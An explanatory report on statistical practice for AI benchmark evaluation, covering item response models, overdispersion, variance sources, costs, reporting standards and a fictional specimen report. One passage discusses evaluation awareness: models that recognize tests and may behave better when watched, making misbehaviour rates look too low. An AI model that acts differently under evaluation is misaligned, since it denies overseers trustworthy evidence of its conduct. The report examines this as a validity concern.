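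Suppose the average over all domains is 50% and a model gets 9 of 10 items right in one domain. The most probable accuracy for that domain is 51% if the standard deviation between domains is 0.1 in log-odds, and 78% if it is 1. An evaluator with few domains and ten items in each could get either answer depending on the prior. Small evaluations therefore need the kind of check that Llewellyn and colleagues made. They tried several priors and found that their results changed only when the prior was very specific.

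The assumed spread of difficulty can be wrong even when the average is right. Average accuracy is 50% both when success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and when half of the items are certain successes and the rest certain failures, but pass^5 is 17% in the first case and 50% in the second. A bell curve for difficulty may not fit a benchmark that mixes trivial and impossible tasks. Tironi and colleagues use several Beta distributions for this reason, although a single one was enough for the 3,600 science questions with five runs per item.

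A single ability scale assumes that models which do better on one item tend to do better on the others. Safety benchmarks often violate this assumption. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports three broad dimensions in a set of safety benchmarks, which it interprets as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Together they explained 77% of the variation between models. Some benchmarks ranked models in nearly opposite orders, so a single "safety" score would depend mostly on how many items of each kind the set contained. One remedy is to estimate a separate ability for each benchmark, as *AI Cartography* (2026) does, but that takes more data.

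Estimates of item difficulty are unreliable when few models are tested. If 22 models each attempt an item once and each has about a 50% chance, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.43 in log-odds. With five models it is about 0.89, so a 50% chance could plausibly be estimated as anything from 29% to 71%. Running the five models more often reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show whether the item would be hard for other models.

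Testing many models on every item takes a lot of compute, so *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text. Zhang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that difficulty depends on which model is answering. A question that is easy for most models may be hard for the one being evaluated, so they prefer to measure difficulty from repeated runs of that model alone. This avoids assuming that all models share one difficulty scale, but the results can't be used to compare models that took different tests.

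### Checking the fit

A prior predictive check, which Luettgau and colleagues recommend, can reveal some problems before the analysis uses any results. The evaluator simulates scores from the prior alone and checks whether they look realistic. With the prior for coding and reasoning described above, the simulation would almost never produce scores for the two domains as far apart as 47% and 84%, which would have been a reason to widen the prior.

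The next step is to check that the computer has found the posterior. Most multilevel models have no exact solution, so programs explore the possible values by taking random steps. Luettgau and colleagues run four of these searches separately and compare them. If the searches settle on different values, the output is unusable. Agreement means only that the calculation worked, so a badly chosen model can still pass.

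A posterior predictive check can reveal bad modelling choices by simulating new results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. Suppose the fitted model predicts a 50% chance of success on many items, each run ten times. Under a binomial model, only 0.2% of those items should have zero or ten successes, compared with 35% under the beta-binomial model with *κ* = 1. An evaluator who finds that a third of the items have zero or ten successes can therefore rule out the binomial model.

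Evaluators can also compare how well different statistical models predict results that they haven't seen. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, did this with data on 95 known software vulnerabilities. Ten small or inexpensive language models had searched for each one four times, both with and without a briefing about the code. The score below adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that each statistical model gives to held-out results, so a higher (less negative) score is better:

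| Statistical model | Predictive score | Gap to the best (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch with beta-binomial | −1,769.1 | – |
| Two-parameter with beta-binomial | −1,774.7 | 5.6 (6.3) |
| Two-parameter with ordinary chance | −1,879.5 | 110.4 (21.1) |
| Rasch with ordinary chance | −1,924.1 | 155.0 (21.4) |

Allowing for overdispersion greatly improved the predictions. The discrimination parameter seemed useful when the model allowed only for ordinary chance variation, but it added nothing with the beta-binomial, so it had probably been compensating for the missing overdispersion. This supports Buran and Čadek's result on a third benchmark, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both of them also worked on *HoF-Bench*.

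All four statistical models assume that finding vulnerabilities is a single ability, so the comparison doesn't show that it is one. Simecek and colleagues chose not to look for more abilities because four runs per vulnerability were too few.

Evaluators should choose which results to hold out based on the claim they want to make. Holding out individual results tests predictions for known models on known items. Testing predictions for new items or new models requires holding out all results for those items or models. Llewellyn and colleagues spread each human-labelled group of prompts across the parts of their data, so they tested how well their method predicts new versions of familiar attacks. Holding out entire groups would have tested it on unfamiliar attacks.

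A model comparison can also test two changes at once. On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model with effects for reasoning effort predicted better than a null model that lacked both the beta-binomial component and those effects. They took this as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the beta-binomial component alone could explain the improvement. A cleaner test would compare two beta-binomial models that differ only in whether they include reasoning effort. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and it helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

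## Reporting a distribution instead of one score

Evaluators can measure how much a score might change, but most published results are still a single percentage. Developers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results for only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed.

Scores vary for reasons evaluators can identify, such as the choice of items, the prompt wording, chance on each run and the judge. Depending on their work, users may care about performance with the best template or the worst, and about one success in many attempts or success every time. An average doesn't show these differences. Models A and B, for example, both score 70% but suit different users.

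An agent's score also varies with the computer it works on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. It scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict maximum. Up to about three times the recommended level, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set the limits for version 4.0.

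### Variation in outcomes and uncertainty about an average

A reported distribution can describe either outcomes or belief. A distribution of outcomes shows how the model behaves, for example how its score varies from run to run. A distribution of belief shows how well the evaluator knows an average, and it is the only one of the two that narrows with more data.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, a procedure for evaluating models that write software, keeps the two apart by reporting stability (variation between runs) separately from estimation uncertainty. In the worked example, two models repeatedly attempted the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, at a temperature of 2.0 to exaggerate the randomness:

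| Model | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 30 | 93.4% | 1.1 points | 92.9% to 93.8% |
| qwen2.5-coder:7b | 67 | 82.4% | 2.0 points | 81.9% to 82.9% |

The evaluator knows Qwen's average score to within about half a point, but Qwen's next run could easily score anywhere from 78% to 86%. Four times as many runs would halve the width of the interval for the average. Scores would still vary just as much from run to run, but the evaluator could estimate that variation more precisely.

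A report could give Qwen's result as 82.4% ± 2.0 (standard deviation), ± 0.5 (confidence interval) or ± 0.2 (standard error). All three are correct, so the report has to state which one it uses.

These intervals also apply only to benchmark accuracy, because Ortin calculates them by resampling whole runs on the same 164 problems. Miller's formula gives a much wider interval for generalized accuracy, about 4.3 points either side of Qwen's average and 3.2 either side of Gemini's. The 11-point gap between the models is still clear.

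### What a full design costs

The most obvious objection is that repeated evaluation is expensive. If *N* items each go through *T* templates and *R* runs, the evaluator pays for *N* × *T* × *R* answers. For generalized accuracy over a wider population of items and templates, the standard error is

*SE² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(template)/T + σ²(item, template)/(NT) + σ²(run)/(NTR)*

The costs below are based on Claude Fable 5.2. At launch in November 2026, it cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so a question with 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost about $0.20. Longer tasks cost far more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of $26.54 per task across the nine evaluations in its index, several of which test agents.

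Suppose a model averages 70%, with variances of 0.10 for items, 0.0004 for templates (a standard deviation of 2 points), 0.02 for item–template combinations and 0.09 for runs:

| Design | Answers | Standard error (points) | Cost, short questions | Cost, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one template, one run | 200 | 3.8 | $41 | $5,300 |
| 200 items, 20 templates shared out among them, one run | 200 | 3.3 | $41 | $5,300 |
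| 200 items, 5 templates each, 2 runs | 2,000 | 2.5 | $410 | $53,000 |
| 200 items, 20 templates each, 10 runs | 40,000 | 2.3 | $8,200 | $1.06 million |
| 800 items, 20 templates shared out among them, one run | 800 | 1.7 | $160 | $21,000 |

The full design requires 200 times as many answers as the simplest one but reduces the standard error by less than half, because it still has only 200 items. Spreading the 20 templates across the items, with one template per item, improves the estimate without requiring more answers. If more items are available, 800 answers to different questions give a better estimate than 40,000 answers to the same 200.

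Designs that use few runs measure the average well but not the variation. With 200 items and 20 shared templates, each template gets only ten items, so its score has a standard error of about 14 points. Measuring how much wording matters requires running the same items through several templates, and measuring how consistent the model is requires repeating some runs. A subset of the items may be enough for both.

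A pilot study like Messing's can show which source of variation is largest before the evaluator spends most of the budget. Lior and colleagues similarly use a cheap model to decide how many prompts to try. A pilot with 30 items, five templates and two runs takes 300 answers, which would cost about $60 for short questions and $8,000 for long tasks. A pilot this small gives only rough estimates. Even without other noise, a standard deviation of 2 points estimated from five templates is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7.

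Adaptive sampling saves money during the evaluation. Ortin starts with a minimum number of runs, then adds one at a time until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out. In the HumanEval example, the target was an interval no more than one point wide. Gemini met it with the minimum of 30 runs, though about 19 would have been enough. Qwen, which was less consistent, needed 67.

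This rule can stop too early when the first runs happen to be unusually similar, which lowers the interval's coverage. Ortin therefore recommends assessing the stopping rule and the coverage together.

Sometimes one run is enough. To motivate repeated runs, Ortin invents three models whose scores have standard deviations of 15 to 34 points between runs. The two real models had standard deviations of only 1.1 and 2.0 points, even at an unusually high temperature. One run of each would almost certainly have ranked them correctly. Repeated runs matter more when models are close, when the benchmark is small or when someone needs to know how consistent the answers are.

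### Decisions that need one number

Deciding whether to deploy a model, or which model to rank first on a leaderboard, can require a single number, but that number doesn't have to be the average score.

Suppose a company requires an accuracy of 75%, and a model scores 77% with a standard error of 2.5 points. The score meets the requirement, but with a flat prior there is only about a 79% probability that the true accuracy is above 75%. If deploying a bad model would cost the company four times as much as rejecting a good one, it should deploy only when that probability exceeds 80%, so this model narrowly fails. A company that would lose the same amount from either mistake should accept the model on the same evidence.

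The right number therefore depends on how much errors would harm the user, which a developer can't know in advance. If the developer publishes the distribution, each user can calculate the number they need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

A developer who reports more numbers also has more chances to advertise the most flattering one. Preregistration limits this. The network describes it as best practice to document and approve the experiments and a draft report before work on the model begins. The developer can still publish a single headline figure, but has to choose it before seeing the results.

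### Arbitrary prompts and items

The distribution of scores over 20 templates depends on who wrote the templates. Reporting a score from only one template has the same problem, since it gives that template all the weight. It is better to state which population of prompts the templates represent and, if possible, to sample them from real requests.

Evaluators should average only over differences in setup that users can't control or don't care about, and report results for the others separately. For example, Anthropic notes that tight memory limits reward agents that write efficient code, whereas generous limits reward agents that use heavy tools well. Combining results from both would produce a distribution that doesn't describe performance under either limit.

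The network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score, so that choosing prompts on the test items doesn't inflate it. On a 200-item benchmark, this would leave 40 to 60 items for the final score. With 50 items, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 6.5 points, twice what it would be with all 200. The network acknowledges that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. On a small benchmark, an evaluator may do better to tune on a different set of questions.

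### Error bars on an invalid test

Precise error bars can make a bad test look scientific. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Adding a confidence interval doesn't change that. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and what claims that measurement supports.

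These questions are harder to answer when a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more transcripts will only narrow the interval around an estimated rate of misbehaviour that is too low.

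A narrow interval isn't evidence that a test is valid, but it is still worth reporting. A bare score from the same test would be just as invalid, and readers wouldn't know how precise it was. Evaluators should state their claim next to the interval, along with the evidence that the test supports it. They can also measure some threats to validity, for instance by comparing a model's behaviour with and without cues that it is being tested.

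### Official guidance

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and making suitably qualified claims.

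Comments on the draft closed on March 31, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. In November it opened a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft in its guidance for outside evaluators. It completed the guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises evaluators to run several trials per item, start with a small pilot to limit costs, use power analysis to choose the number of items, and check automated judges against human grades. It also advises them to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.

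Two evaluators could follow that last instruction and still mislead anyone who compares their charts, if one draws standard errors and the other draws 95% intervals. The document's scope excludes interpreting results, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether a 2-point lead matters or what a score indicates about real work. It also excludes agent evaluations, although the network thinks many of the document's practices apply to them. The document doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

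### Two attempts at a standard procedure

Researchers have turned much of this advice into software. Ortin's reporting standard, released in September 2026 with a Python package, requires a measure of quality, a measure of stability and a confidence interval for each main result. Evaluators must also report the number of runs, the stopping rule, the exact model version, the prompts, the date and the number of tokens used. Its procedure uses the Wilson interval for results scored as right or wrong.

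By default, Ortin compares independent sets of runs using Cliff's delta, the share of run pairs in which the first model scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. Gemini scored higher than Qwen in every pair, so the delta was 1.0, the maximum. But scores vary less from run to run on longer benchmarks, so with 100 times as many similar problems, even a 1-point gap would give a delta close to 1.0. The gap in accuracy, which Ortin also requires evaluators to report, is therefore a better measure of practical importance.

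The Python library *evalci*, from July 2026, takes a table with one row for each model's result on each item. A single command returns the gap between two models, its 95% interval and a p-value. Other commands handle related items, correct for multiple comparisons and calculate how many items are needed. The standard table has columns for repeated runs and subsets of items, but none for the prompt template or the judge, so a user could easily overlook both. The default sample size calculation treats the models as two separate groups, so evaluators planning a paired test need to use the simulation option.

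As a demonstration, the *evalci* developer reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 pairs. But only the total scores were public, so the analysis couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. The three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points on 14,042 questions. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, all three would probably have been significant with item-level results, so the example supports publishing those results more than it supports treating the models as tied.

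### What a developer and a public index report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 expresses some of its most important uncertainty in words. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because recent incidents had made it less certain. Words may suit a judgement that combines many kinds of evidence, but readers can't tell whether "some uncertainty" means a 5% or a 30% chance of being wrong.

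According to cheema, the evaluation-awareness figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 7-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, depending on the number of transcripts. With 100 independent transcripts per model, the 95% interval for the gap would extend 13.5 points either side, and with 400 it would extend 6.8. Neither interval would account for mistakes by the judge that scored the transcripts.

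Anthropic states in its launch announcement that the 5.2 models generate output "up to 30% faster" than their predecessors. This figure is only the top of a distribution, but most customers would want to know the typical improvement. These examples all come from one company and may not be typical of other laboratories.

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine evaluations into one number, and the summary for Claude Fable 5.2 lists a score of 65. A single number is convenient for ranking models but hides their separate strengths.

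Artificial Analysis reports intervals with the scores on its 55-task leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 1,271, with a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 1,204 and an interval of 1,176 to 1,232. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts a rating gap into an expected win rate, the 67-point lead means that Fable would win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 54% to 65%.

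The interval shows how uncertain we are about Fable's average advantage, and it supports calling Fable the better model on this test. But Fable's 60% win rate means a user would still prefer Sonnet's scene about four times in ten. More votes would narrow the interval without making Fable win more often.

### A specimen report

The following report is for a fictional model, Heron, which an insurance company wants to use to draft answers to customers' questions. The company requires at least 72% accuracy, and a person will check every draft.

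| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of the 50,000 questions received in October that Heron would answer correctly, averaged equally over ten templates |
| Items | 400 questions drawn at random from the 50,000 |
| Templates and runs | The ten templates that staff have proposed, three runs each (12,000 answers) |
| Setup | Exact model version, host, dates, temperature, full prompts and code in an appendix |
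| Average accuracy | 78.5%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 82%, after correction for judge error |
| Spread across templates | 76% to 84% by the judge's verdicts |
| Spread across runs | With the same template, 70% of questions right in all three runs and 90% right in at least one, by the judge's verdicts |
| Grader error | People checked one random answer to each question. The judge wrongly accepted 12 of the 400 and wrongly rejected 4, so its scores were about 2 points too high |
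| Claim supported | Heron's average accuracy on October's questions is above the 72% minimum |
| Claims not supported | That every template meets the minimum, that accuracy will be the same in other months, or that Heron is safe to use without review |

The judge accepted 80.5% of all 12,000 answers. In the human-checked sample, it accepted 81% while people accepted 79%, so subtracting the two-point difference gives a corrected average of 78.5%. The interval allows for the choice of questions and for uncertainty about the judge's error. It treats the ten templates as fixed because the company will use one of them.

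Heron's average score would be enough to approve it, but the spread across templates could change how the company uses it. After the same correction, Heron scores about 74% with the weakest template (interval roughly 70% to 78%), so its true accuracy with that template could be below the minimum. It scores about 82% with the best template, but the company should check that figure on new questions before relying on it.

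The second and third runs hardly narrow the interval for the average, but they show that Heron's answers to about one question in five are right on some attempts and wrong on others. The person checking the drafts therefore can't assume that Heron will get a question right again just because it did once.
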